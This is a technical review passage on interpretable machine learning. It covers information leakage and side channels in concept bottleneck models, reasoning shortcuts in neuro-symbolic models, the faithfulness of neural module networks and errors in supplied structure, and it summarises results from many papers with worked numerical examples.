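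In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) use "leakage" to mean decisions that relevant information does not support. Their metric, Irrelevant Concept Contribution, measures how much irrelevant concepts contribute to a decision. They used it to compare architectures, training strategies and decision processes, and found that a model can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on common image datasets using only relevant concepts that count in favour of the answer. This is encouraging for the step from concepts to answer, but the metric would probably not reveal the code in the striped example, because stripes are a relevant property of both species.

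### Side channels and the sheep that needed no vocabulary

Leakage through a concept value is hard to spot because the extra information is mixed into the value itself, whereas a side channel is a visible part of the design. In a hybrid concept bottleneck model, f receives both the concept estimates ĉ and ψ(x), a list of unnamed numbers computed from the photograph. The unnamed units in CB-LLM and the residual in Steerling-8B do the same job in language models. If f is linear, anyone can split a score exactly into the part that comes from the named concepts and the rest.

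Ordinary joint training doesn't make f rely on the named concepts. If ψ(x) can carry all the information needed for the answer, the concept scores may be accurate yet have almost no effect on it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that correcting the concepts did not improve the answers of a bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. Corrections still worked in models with a small side channel.

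Moreau and colleagues describe a compromise, CT-CBM, that has a side channel only during training. The side channel captures information that the concepts miss, and the designers then remove the channel, much as users of gradient routing delete a block of neurons. The remaining concepts are easier to detect, but there are far fewer of them.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, studied an unintended side channel. They wanted to estimate pain in sheep from photographs, using a clinical scale that describes signs such as tightened eyes and ears turned backwards. Their first model located up to nine regions of the face (eyes, ears and nose) and converted each into a vector describing its appearance. It compared each vector with 12 phrases from the clinical scale, four for each type of region, and combined a weighted mixture of the phrases with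 the appearance vector. It then predicted one of three pain levels from the result. The weights showed which phrase each region matched best, so the explanation seemed to be part of the computation.

Those weights looked sensible, and the part of the network that controlled how much of the text to let in stayed open. But when the researchers removed a whole phrase, the model's output score changed by only about 0.0001. The phrase with the most weight agreed with the predicted pain level in 32.6% of regions, about the same as picking one of the three levels at random. The phrases are the same for every sheep, so all information about a particular sheep came from its photograph. The appearance vector already carried that information, so nothing in training pushed the model to rely on the phrases.

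Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then closed the appearance path, so the classifier could use only scores for the clinical signs. They trained these scores on labels for each region's state. This lowered Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, by 0.05 to 0.10. The model identified a region's state correctly 80.1% of the time.

They also trained the same design without the region labels. Concept accuracy fell to 10.9%, while agreement on the pain level did not change. The classifier still received only the 12 scores, but those scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after. Closing a side channel can therefore force all the information through the named scores without making them match their names, and the accuracy of the final answer does not show whether they match.

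The 80.1% accuracy is lower than the 86.9% a program would get by always answering with the most common state, since most regions look normal. Better evidence that the model had learned the signs is that it recovered the rarer signs of pain at 3.5 to 8.3 times their base rates. Letting neighbouring regions exchange information raised kappa by 0.078 but lowered concept accuracy by 11 percentage points, because the score for an ear then partly described the eyes and nose.

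### Rounding the concepts

Hard concepts are the simplest remedy. If the model rounds 0.99 and 0.90 to 1 before f receives them, the code in the striped example disappears and f can no longer distinguish the species.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable figures for soft and hard concepts. The table shows each model's classification accuracy on the bird photographs and on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs with labelled attributes.

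| Model | Birds | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% | 87.6% |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% | 85.3% |
| Soft, independent | 63.9% | 85.2% |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% | 83.6% |
| Ordinary network | 91.9% | 89.3% |

For birds, the soft joint model leads the other concept models by about six points. Soft values can express uncertainty about a concept, but that doesn't seem to explain the lead, because they gave no advantage when the two parts were trained independently. Some of the lead probably comes from leakage, though joint training may also help by improving the concepts that matter most for the answer.

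Rounding doesn't stop all leakage either. Makonnen and colleagues note that Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage with hard concepts, although it was weaker. Mistakes in g's outputs are one possible cause. If g wrongly reports a spotted tail in most photographs of one species, an f trained on g's outputs can learn to treat "spotted tail" as a sign of that species. With 112 yes-or-no values, many such patterns are possible. Training f on the true concepts prevents it from learning them, so the combination most secure against leakage is hard concepts with independent training, which is also among the least accurate in the table.

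### Penalising extra information

Almudévar and colleagues try to keep soft values but remove what they shouldn't contain. Their minimal concept bottleneck models add a penalty for any information about the photograph that remains in a unit zⱼ once its concept cⱼ is known:

I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ).

If this is zero, the unit contains only its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the designers set a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance between the unit's value and the target. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the unit's value.

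In the striped example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 correspond to logits of 4.6 and 2.2. The penalty would pull both logits towards 3, and once they were close, the noise would hide the gap. An expert's correction would also have a definite meaning, because "striped" is now represented by a logit of 3, a value that f received throughout training. Almudévar and colleagues extend the method to concepts with several categories or a continuous range, and report that it improves interpretability and corrections over existing alternatives.

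The designers still have to choose how heavily to weight the penalty against the task loss, because a weak penalty leaves some leakage and a strong one leaves the model unable to distinguish the two striped species.

Galliamov and colleagues penalise something slightly different. With X for the photograph, Z for an earlier hidden representation, C for the concept layer and Y for the answer, training maximises

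I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β·I(X; C),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. On the bird data, this raised the accuracy of all seven designs they tried, including the hard independent model, which went from 64.4% to about 69%. On aPY, a third image dataset, their soft joint model rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, close to the ordinary network's 86.6%. Results on AwA2 were mixed, and several designs became slightly worse. They also report much less leakage and more predictable responses to corrections.

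This penalty may not remove the most useful leaks, because it applies to all information about the photograph, whether or not it belongs to the concept. In the striped example, the code adds 1 bit to I(C; Y) because it reveals the species. It also adds 1 bit each to I(X; C) and I(Z; C), because it comes from the photograph by way of Z. The objective therefore gains 2 − β, so the code increases the objective whenever β is below 2. A larger β would also penalise information about real stripes. The method should be good at removing details that don't help with the answer, which fits the gains in accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues' penalty is better targeted because it doesn't penalise the concept's own information.

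### Captions as the bottleneck

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of numbers with ordinary sentences. An existing vision-language model writes several captions for each photograph, usually five, following a checklist of properties such as colour, shape and texture. A separate text classifier learns to predict the class from the captions and averages its scores over them. The classifier never receives the photograph, and the captioning model is frozen, so training cannot make it encode hidden information for the classifier in the captions. For these reasons, the paper calls the design free of leakage "by construction".

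The design rules out the training pressure that produced the code in the striped example, and it has no side channel. But a caption can contain far more than a list of properties. Cagliyan and colleagues had to delete the names of classes and broader groups from the captions, because the captioning model sometimes wrote them despite instructions not to. Even after the names are deleted, the wording may still depend on which species the model recognised. The model might write "striped" for one species and "with fine stripes" for another because people usually describe those species that way, even if the stripes in the two photographs look alike. The classifier can also use the length of a caption, the order in which it mentions things, or a remark about the water behind the bird.

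People can at least read a remark about water, which is an advantage over a gap between 0.99 and 0.90. It is harder to find out which words mattered. The text classifier is an ordinary neural network, and Cagliyan and colleagues identify its concepts post hoc, by erasing phrases and measuring how far the score for the class falls. They consider only correctly classified training images and set any negative effect to zero, so a phrase that counted against the class would not appear. They report competitive accuracy and find that editing the captions changes the answers in predictable ways. A stronger test would be to have a second language model, which had not seen the photographs, rewrite every caption with the same properties in different words. If accuracy fell, the classifier had relied partly on the wording.

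### The case for keeping some leakage

All these remedies treat leakage as a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this approach makes concept models impractical, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If the list lacks "scales", for example, a model that uses only the list will struggle to identify reptiles. Labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every property a task will need. Language models can write the lists, but the resulting concept models are usually still less accurate than ordinary ones, and specialised fields may have properties that language models can't recognise. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that few people will accept a large loss of accuracy for readability, and concludes that the missing information has to reach f somehow.

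What matters then is where the extra information goes. Suppose the representation of concept i consists of a part C̄ᵢ that changes when someone corrects the concept and a remainder Rᵢ that stays as it was. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders together hold everything in the photograph that helps to predict the answer and that the true concepts leave out.
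- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Once the rest of the representation is known, the correctable part adds as much about the answer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

The subscript −i means all the concepts except i. The original striped model fails both conditions. It has no remainder, and its one correctable number reveals the species even though the true concept contains no information about species. A benign version would have a second, unnamed number r that is 1 for species A and 0 for species B, with a score such as 10r − 5. An expert could then confirm the stripes without changing the answer.

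To encourage this arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = the average of L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ).

The notation C := c means that the training program replaces every predicted concept with its true value before f computes the answer, so the term is the task loss after an expert has corrected every concept. In the original striped model, the correction gives both species a score of 5, so the loss for a photograph of species B rises from about 0.01 to about 5. Training can reduce this loss only by moving the species information somewhere the correction doesn't overwrite.

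A short proof connects the term to sufficiency. After full correction, f receives the true concepts C and the remainder R. The lowest average loss that any f could reach is H(Y | C, R), which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so lowering this loss means raising I(Y; R | C). But the proof assumes that corrections are already localised. To explain localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the corrected value directly is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere.

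The term requires only one more pass through f, and it lengthened training by 10% in one concept embedding model. Several existing methods do something similar. Independent training is the limiting case in which the new term outweighs everything else, and concept embedding models normally learn with a random quarter of their concepts corrected.

#### Results with the new loss term

The main experiments use the bird photographs. Every bird of a species has the same labels, so the full set of 112 identifies the species, even though a real bird's visible attributes may not. Espinosa Zarlenga made the list incomplete by randomly keeping 7 of the 28 attribute groups, a total of 22 concepts.

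An independent bottleneck model with these 22 concepts identified 47.6% of species, while the hybrid model with 500 extra units and the new loss term identified 73.3%. The hybrid model detected the concepts about as well. Given a bird with an attribute and one without it, it ranked them correctly 93.7% of the time on average, compared with 93.9% for the independent model. Correcting the hybrid model's concepts improved its answers, whereas corrections had not helped the same design without the new term. After several corrections, the hybrid model was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected.

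Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the two models use concepts in the same way. Both have a linear f, so one can list the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, out of 522 inputs in the hybrid model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, and a hybrid model without the new term shared only 2.0 with an independent one.

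Another experiment used a network with no concept loss. During training, the program overwrote 22 of the network's neurons with the true concept values when it calculated the new term. This was the only training signal that linked those neurons to the concepts. After training, the neurons ranked birds by their assigned attribute correctly about 81% of the time, and correcting the neurons' values improved the network's answers.

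Similar patterns appeared on four other datasets or dataset versions, including one with 143 automatically chosen concepts and one with only 9 of 85 animal attributes. The exceptions make sense because a soft bottleneck has no remainder, so a correction erases whatever had leaked. With the nine animal attributes, a jointly trained soft bottleneck benefited from the new term before correction, but its accuracy fell as experts' values replaced its own.

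Espinosa Zarlenga argues that these results show leakage doesn't necessarily make a concept model uncorrectable or less interpretable by the usual measures, and that critics who say it does should define interpretability in an experimentally testable way. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would give an equally partial explanation and be much less accurate.

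### What the defence leaves unanswered

The last point is open to question because it conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining a model's answer. An incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain the first, but it can fully explain the second if the model has no leakage. Someone with the leak-free model's 22 concept scores and its weights can recompute its answer exactly, even though the answer is wrong more than half the time. For the hybrid model, they would also need the 500 unnamed numbers. This gives critics the testable definition they were asked for, which is how often a person with only the named concepts can work out what the model will answer.

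Comparing weights doesn't show whether a model relies mainly on its named concepts, because the five largest weights may belong to concepts while the other inputs together decide the result. For example, five concepts that contribute 3 points each add 15 to a score, but 500 units that contribute 0.1 each add 50. The difference of 26 percentage points between the two bird models must come largely from information outside the concepts. A direct check would be to apply activation patching to the side channel, by keeping the concept scores of one photograph, inserting the unnamed values from another, and counting how often the answer changes.

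The two conditions also don't limit what kind of information the remainder holds. It may be a tail shape that nobody listed or the forest behind the bird. Both count as sufficient if they predict the species in the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. They are a general problem, but protection from them is one of the reasons people give for using a concept layer. In Koh and colleagues' test with shuffled backgrounds, the bottleneck models made fewer mistakes than the ordinary network. Adding a side channel of 500 units means background information can reach the prediction again.

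*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied corrections on images unlike those in training and found a weakness in current concept models. Espinosa Zarlenga's later defence cites it for the claim that leakage can severely reduce the benefit of corrections on such images. The 2025 paper also proposes MixCEM, a design that keeps the concept and the remainder separate. MixCEM was more accurate than strong alternatives on both familiar and unfamiliar images, with and without corrections, so the damage may be avoidable.

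It is also hard to establish whether a given model's leakage is benign. Nobody can reliably calculate the localisation condition for large representations, and Espinosa Zarlenga says the field still needs a general measure of benign leakage. For now, the main evidence that a model meets the condition is that it responds well to simulated corrections, which the new loss term also trains it to do.

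## Whether a named part does the job its name states

A designer can close every side channel, round each concept to 0 or 1 and compute the answer with a rule that people wrote. This prevents leakage and lets anyone check the step from concepts to answer. But the concepts may be wrong in a consistent way that never causes a wrong answer during training. The sheep model that Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán trained without region labels had a similar fault.

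Researchers have studied the problem most closely in neuro-symbolic models, where a neural network identifies concepts in the input and fixed logical rules turn them into an answer. Concept labels are expensive, so developers usually train these models only on the correct answers and rely on the rules to give each concept its intended meaning.

### Sixty ways to read four digits

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what can go wrong with a model that adds handwritten digits. A network takes two pictures and outputs a digit for each, and a fixed rule adds the digits. In training, the model is given the correct sum but not the digit each picture shows. Suppose the training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5.

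Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, and six add up to 5. If the network reads each picture separately, it can combine any of the ten with any of the six, so 60 ways of reading the four digits fit all the training data, and 59 of them are wrong. For example, the network might read 4 as 6, 5 as 3, 3 as 0 and 2 as 5. It would still get every training answer right, because 6 + 3 = 9 and 0 + 5 = 5, but given a 4 and a 2, it would answer 11 instead of 6.

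This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a model satisfies the supplied rules and matches the training labels using concepts that don't have their intended meanings. The addition rule and the labels are both correct here.

Changing a concept and watching the output would not expose the shortcut. If someone changes the reading from 6 to 7, the answer rises from 9 to 10, as it should under the rule. The readings are therefore a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, even though they misdescribe the pictures.

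### Why training cannot tell the readings apart

DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, computes the probability of an answer y for an input x as

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x),

where the sum covers every combination of concepts c that gives y under the rules. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the correct answer. For the first sum, a network that is certain of (4, 5) gives the answer 9 a probability of 1 and has a loss of zero. A network that is certain of (6, 3) has exactly the same loss.

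*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a concept predictor that reaches the lowest possible training loss without matching the true concepts. Longer training or a better optimiser can't remove the shortcut, because the training loss is already as low as it can go.

They also show how to count the shortcuts in a task before training anything. Let g be the true concepts, β the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and α a function that replaces the true concepts with the ones the network reports. The network answers every training example correctly if

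β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The intended function, which leaves g unchanged, satisfies this condition, and every other function that does so is a shortcut. The count assumes that the input determines the true concepts and that the concepts determine the answer.

A network can have many ways to get the concepts wrong and still give the right answers, even when the data contain every possible combination of concepts. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, count the functions that fit the data for three bits and a rule that reports whether the number of 1s is odd. Four of the eight combinations give "odd" and four give "even". The network can replace each combination with any of the four that give the same answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 functions fit, and only one of them gets every bit right.

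A network can also split its probability among several readings, such as half on (4, 5) and half on (6, 3), and still have a loss of zero. For systems like DeepProbLog, the 2023 analysis shows that, under the same assumptions, these mixtures contain only readings that the formula already counts. If the formula counts only one reading, no mixture is possible, and a model with the lowest possible loss must have the intended concepts.

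Four things determine the count:

- **The rules.** If two yes-or-no concepts enter the rule 2C₁ + C₂, the four combinations give four different answers and no shortcut is possible. With the rule "C₁ or C₂", three combinations give the same answer.
- **The training data.** Each new combination of true concepts adds a condition that α has to satisfy.
- **The training objective.** A loss for wrong concepts, for example, rules out readings that the loss on answers would accept.
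- **The network.** A network that reads each picture separately cannot exchange the two digits in a pair, whereas one that sees both at once can.

### How often trained models take a shortcut

A network may not learn a shortcut that exists, so Marconato and colleagues tested how often this happens. They trained DeepProbLog and two other systems on the three-bit task and on digit addition, using every possible combination, until they had 30 models of each system that fitted the data almost perfectly. On the three-bit task, all the models had learned a shortcut, even though their input was the three true bits and they only had to copy them. On addition, 83% to 100% of the models had learned one, depending on the system.

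The proportion fell to zero on both tasks when the researchers made the models read each bit or digit separately. On the three-bit task, a single reader that swapped 0 and 1 would flip all three bits and turn an odd number of 1s into an even number, which training would penalise. But this depends on the rule, since with two bits, flipping both leaves the answer unchanged and one shortcut remains possible.

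Reading the digits separately is also not enough when the training data are incomplete. In another experiment, the training set had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The three systems had F1 scores between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums, but less than 1 on the digits. Random guessing would score higher on the digits, so these models were consistently wrong.

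A third test used photographs from real driving. It had 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and rules connecting them to actions such as stopping or turning left. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the scene contained.

In the simplest driving shortcut, a network reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian. If the rule is to stop for either, the network still always chooses the right action. If someone reused it in an ambulance, with an extra rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, it would drive on with people in the road. Anyone who only wants accurate answers under the original rules can ignore the confusion, but people who supply named concepts usually want to read them, check them or use them elsewhere.

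### Modules that do each other's work

People can also name a part after an operation instead of a property. A neural module network, introduced in 2016, answers a question by running a short program in which each step is a small neural network. To check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, it runs *find[dogs]*, passes the result to *filter[black]*, counts the objects before and after filtering, and compares the two counts.

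*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) was among the first papers to measure whether such modules do their jobs. Earlier researchers had mostly inspected a few examples. The main test used NLVR2, a dataset in which a model must decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The researchers gave the model the correct program for each sentence, so errors in choosing the steps could not affect the result.

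Modules such as *find* and *filter* give each candidate box in a photograph a probability of containing the module's target. For 536 examples, people drew the boxes that each module should select. The researchers compared these with the boxes the module had given a probability above 0.5, and counted two boxes as matching if they overlapped by more than half of their combined area. Module-wise faithfulness is the F1 score of this comparison, averaged over examples. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the candidate boxes did not always fit the objects.

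| Version of the network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counter, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small counter, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version scored within half a point of an ordinary network's 71.7%, but its modules hardly did what their names suggest. In one example, *find* gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the count was still right. The flexible counter received the visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities, so it could find and filter the objects itself. Training could therefore produce correct counts with little improvement in the modules before it.

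The simplest alternative adds the probabilities. It gives clear feedback to the earlier modules, but it counts overlapping boxes twice. It also counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object, even when no object is there. The small counter has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to discount overlapping and doubtful boxes. Like the simple sum, it doesn't receive the visual features.

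The last two changes address other ways a module can go wrong. A language model's representation of a word depends on the words around it, so a module that should find llamas may also receive the information that the sentence is about llamas eating. In one example, the module found none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because none were eating, but it found them once the researchers hid the other words. The other change was to pretrain *find* and *filter* directly on their tasks, using another dataset in which people had already marked the objects.

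Together these changes raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47, still only about half the possible score, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Performance also varied a lot between objects. *Find* scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the data, and 0.05 for safety pins.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested modules that answer questions about a text. Directly supervising the outputs of some modules improved faithfulness without reducing performance. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing made the remaining ones less faithful. For instance, without a module that picks the longest touchdown in a football report, *find[touchdown]* has to pick it, although its name suggests that it finds all touchdowns.

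The evidence is mixed on whether a model copes better with new combinations of steps when its modules do their proper jobs. On a set of text questions that needed operations absent from training, supervising the modules directly raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. But on the photographs, the least faithful of three models tended to generalise best.

Newer systems, in which a language model writes both the program and the concepts it uses, can have a similar problem. Marconato and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that such models sometimes get high accuracy with concepts that don't correspond properly to the input. They expect large-scale pretraining to help with simple properties such as colour and shape, because a model needs those to match images with captions, but they also cite evidence that current vision-language models can misidentify some basic visual concepts.

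### Modules with the right division of the task

Modules may also be unfaithful because the network doesn't learn when to use each one. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) examined this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, using artificial data whose true structure they knew. In the simplest version, each example has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names a rule. The correct output is α_c·x₁ + β_c·x₂, where each rule has its own values of α and β. A modular network has as many modules as rules and, like a mixture of experts, adds up their weighted outputs. Ideally, each module learns one rule.

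The study compared four designs. The first was a single large network. In the second, the modules and their weights could depend on the whole input. In the third, the weights could depend only on c, so that x₁ and x₂ could not interfere with choosing a module by its rule. The fourth had the true division built in, so module 1 always handled rule 1, and so on.

Having the right number of modules did not ensure that each learned one rule. In one trained network, one module was never active and another handled two rules, which Mittal and colleagues call collapse. The ordinary modular design did slightly better overall than the single network, and building in the true division helped more clearly. Specialisation improved performance substantially when a task had many rules but made little difference when it had few. A designer therefore can't assume that a network will find the intended division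 just because it would be useful.

These experiments used unlimited synthetic data and identified the applicable rule for the networks, so real tasks are likely to be harder. They still help explain why labels that assign data to modules, as in GRAM and *DEMix Layers*, can work. If only one module handles the examples of a rule, comparing its output with the correct answers directly tests whether it has learned the rule. In the study by Subramanian and colleagues, the task was also divided correctly among the modules, because the researchers supplied the programs. But those modules worked in sequence, and training checked only the final answer, so one module could make up for another's errors.

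### Adding information until the names fit

Shortcuts survive because several readings fit the training data, so most remedies add information. The table compares these remedies on the four-digit example by giving the exact number of readings that fit the two sums after each piece of information is added, assuming that the network reads each picture separately.

| Added to the two sums | Readings that fit |
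|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Different digits must get different readings | 36 |
| Whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The product of the digits | 4 |
| The product and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |
| The true values of the 5 and the 3 | 1 |

**Reconstruction** is one way to impose the second row. A decoder has to redraw the pictures from the concepts, which is difficult if two digits share a reading. This needs no extra labels, but it can't detect a shortcut that only swaps names, and it doesn't rule out the reading that answers 11 for 4 + 2. In the three-bit task, perfect reconstruction would reduce the 65,536 possibilities to 576. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to a street scene, because the decoder would have to redraw much more than the concepts describe.

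**Training on several tasks at once** can be very effective if the tasks use the same concepts in different ways. In a 2023 test with only three pairs of digits, models trained on sums alone scored about 0 out of 100 at recognizing the digits. Those trained on products scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both scored above 98. But people have to find suitable tasks and collect answers for each, and they can easily overestimate what a task contributes. Marconato and colleagues state that adding the product to the two sums leaves only the intended reading. But a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and 3 and 2 can be swapped in the same way. Four readings therefore remain, and ruling out the other three requires a further task that depends on the order of the digits.

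**More varied data** work in a similar way. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 is especially useful because a network that reads both pictures as the same digit must read them as 5. This fixes the reading of 4, since 4 + 5 = 9, and the sum 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes the other two digits. More generally, if the same network reads all k pictures, and repeating a digit k times gives a different answer for each digit, then a low enough error on the answers guarantees a low error on the digits. The guarantee weakens quickly as k grows, because the bound on the digit error shrinks only as the kth root of the answer error. With two pictures, an answer error of 1% gives a bound on the order of 10%.

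**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy, and concept bottleneck models normally have them. They are one reason the names in Koh and colleagues' bird classifier were mostly accurate. A few labels help a lot if the network processes each object separately, as in the last row of the table. If it processes all the objects together, it may learn the labelled combinations and still use a shortcut for the rest. Marconato and colleagues calculate that the number of labelled combinations needed in that case grows in proportion to the number of possible ones. The 21 driving concepts have about two million possible combinations, although most would never occur.

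Labels also have to be accurate. On the driving photographs, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 and lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. They did not help with left turns, because annotators had often marked the relevant concepts as absent when they were present. According to the 2026 survey, no remedy tried on this dataset has removed every shortcut. Labels from a vision-language model would be cheaper but would include that model's mistakes.

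A model that also learns the step from concepts to answer, as a concept bottleneck model does, can get every concept right and still reason wrongly. Suppose the task is to report 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even, and no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could correctly label each odd digit 1 and each even digit 0, then learn to subtract the second label from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but it gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Marconato and colleagues count this as a joint reasoning shortcut, a type that can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts.

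### Soft priors over concepts

People often know something about how concepts fit together, even when they have no concept labels. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use such knowledge to make some readings less likely without forbidding them. The method multiplies the probability of each combination of concepts c by

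exp(−β·Σ λⱼ·vⱼ(c)),

where vⱼ(c) is 0 if the combination satisfies statement j and up to 1 if it violates it, λⱼ is the importance of that statement, and β sets the strength of the whole prior.

Suppose the statement is that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A network gives red a probability of 0.9 and green 0.8, so the probability of both is 0.72. If β·λ = 2, the method multiplies this by 0.135, and after rescaling, the probability of both falls to about 0.26. A hard rule would reduce it to zero, so the softer method is safer if both lights are sometimes on.

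The effect was clearest on digit addition. The network received both digits at once, so it could swap them. Song and Hoehndorf arranged the data so that the digits came in a known order, and stated that order in the prior. This raised the concept score from about 0.22 with an empty prior to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. A network with full concept labels scored 0.99. Accuracy on the sums was about 99% in all three cases. Without the statement about order, the score fell to 0.26, so the other statements contributed little.

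Also using the rules and the predicted sum to choose the final digits brought nine of ten training runs close to the true concepts, with an average score of 0.92. Much of this success came from applying the rules afterwards, since the network's own predictions remained poor. Processing each digit separately would also prevent the network from using the shortcut of swapping digits, without extra labels, so the test shows that the prior can resolve this ambiguity but not that it is the best way to do so.

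On driving photographs with six concepts, the gain was much smaller. The prior raised the concept score to 0.36, from 0.31 for a version of DeepProbLog. With full concept labels, the score was 0.46. Action accuracy was close to 77% for all three.

Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge that the prior can steer a network away from a shortcut only until the network puts all its probability on one combination. Training uses the ratio Z_y / Z_all, where Z_y is the total weight of the combinations that give the correct answer and Z_all is the total weight of all combinations. If the network puts all its probability on one combination that gives the correct answer, both totals contain only that combination. The ratio is then 1 however strongly the prior disfavours the combination, so a shortcut can still have the best possible loss.

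The method needs no labels, but someone has to supply a statement that distinguishes the intended interpretation from the alternatives, which requires knowing roughly what those alternatives are. Randomly deleting statements made the results worse only gradually. Adding a wrong statement that favoured a particular shortcut pushed the model towards that shortcut.

### Finding out which names to distrust

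When no practical remedy removes every shortcut, people can try to find out which concepts the training data leave undecided. A method called *bears* trains several concept readers to give the right answers while labelling the concepts as differently as possible. In the driving example, one reader might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians, while all of them label green lights the same way. Averaging their outputs gives an uncertain result for pedestrians and red lights and a confident one for green lights. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten readers are enough in practice. Agreement between readers doesn't prove that they have labelled a concept correctly, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

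A single ordinary reader usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty because it estimates each concept independently. Suppose the rule outputs whether two bits differ, and the true bits are 1 and 0. Training can't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), so a suitably uncertain model would give each pair a probability of 0.5. To be equally unsure, a reader that estimates the bits separately has to give each bit a 0.5 probability of being 1. But it then gives (1, 1) a probability of 0.25, and that pair produces the wrong answer. Training penalises this error, so the reader learns to be certain of one pair, which may be the wrong one.

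In Song and Hoehndorf's driving results, the average gap between a model's confidence in its concepts and its actual accuracy was 0.35 with their soft prior and 0.18 with an ensemble of three *bears* readers, although the soft prior identified the concepts more accurately. An ensemble can therefore be more useful to someone deciding which concepts to check. It can also reduce the number of labels needed, because people can label only the concepts on which the readers' predictions differ most. In a 2024 test, this dealt with shortcuts using fewer concept labels than choosing the concepts that an ordinary model predicted with the least confidence.

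## What happens when the supplied structure is wrong

A model can learn a reasoning shortcut even when the rules people supply are correct. Often the supplied structure is itself mistaken, because someone had to write it down before seeing how the task really divides. Take a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays through a list of named concepts. Its designers could make four kinds of error:

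- **A missing concept.** The grade depends on the width of the joint space, but the list doesn't include it.
- **Wrong labels.** The list is fine, but the training data mark bone spurs on knees that have none.
- **False relations.** The designers force the grade to rise with calcification, although in these patients it falls.
- **Misplaced boundaries.** The list has separate concepts for six shapes of bone spur, although only the presence of a spur matters.

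### Fixed constraints and preferences

The harm an error does depends on whether the training data can override it. Suppose a designer gives the true structure a probability of 0.01, and each observation is twice as likely under the truth as under the alternative. By Bayes' rule, the odds start at 1 to 99 and double with each observation, reaching 1,024 to 99 after ten, a probability of about 91%. If the designer starts at zero, the probability stays at zero no matter how many observations follow. The data can then only favour one false structure over another, and the designer may become very confident in the one that fits best.

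Supplied structure can work like a Bayesian prior, even though neural networks don't usually apply Bayes' rule. A strict bottleneck, with hard concepts and no side channel, works like a prior of zero on every function that uses an unlisted property. The weight λ on the concept loss in joint training works more like a low prior probability, because more accurate predictions can outweigh the penalty.

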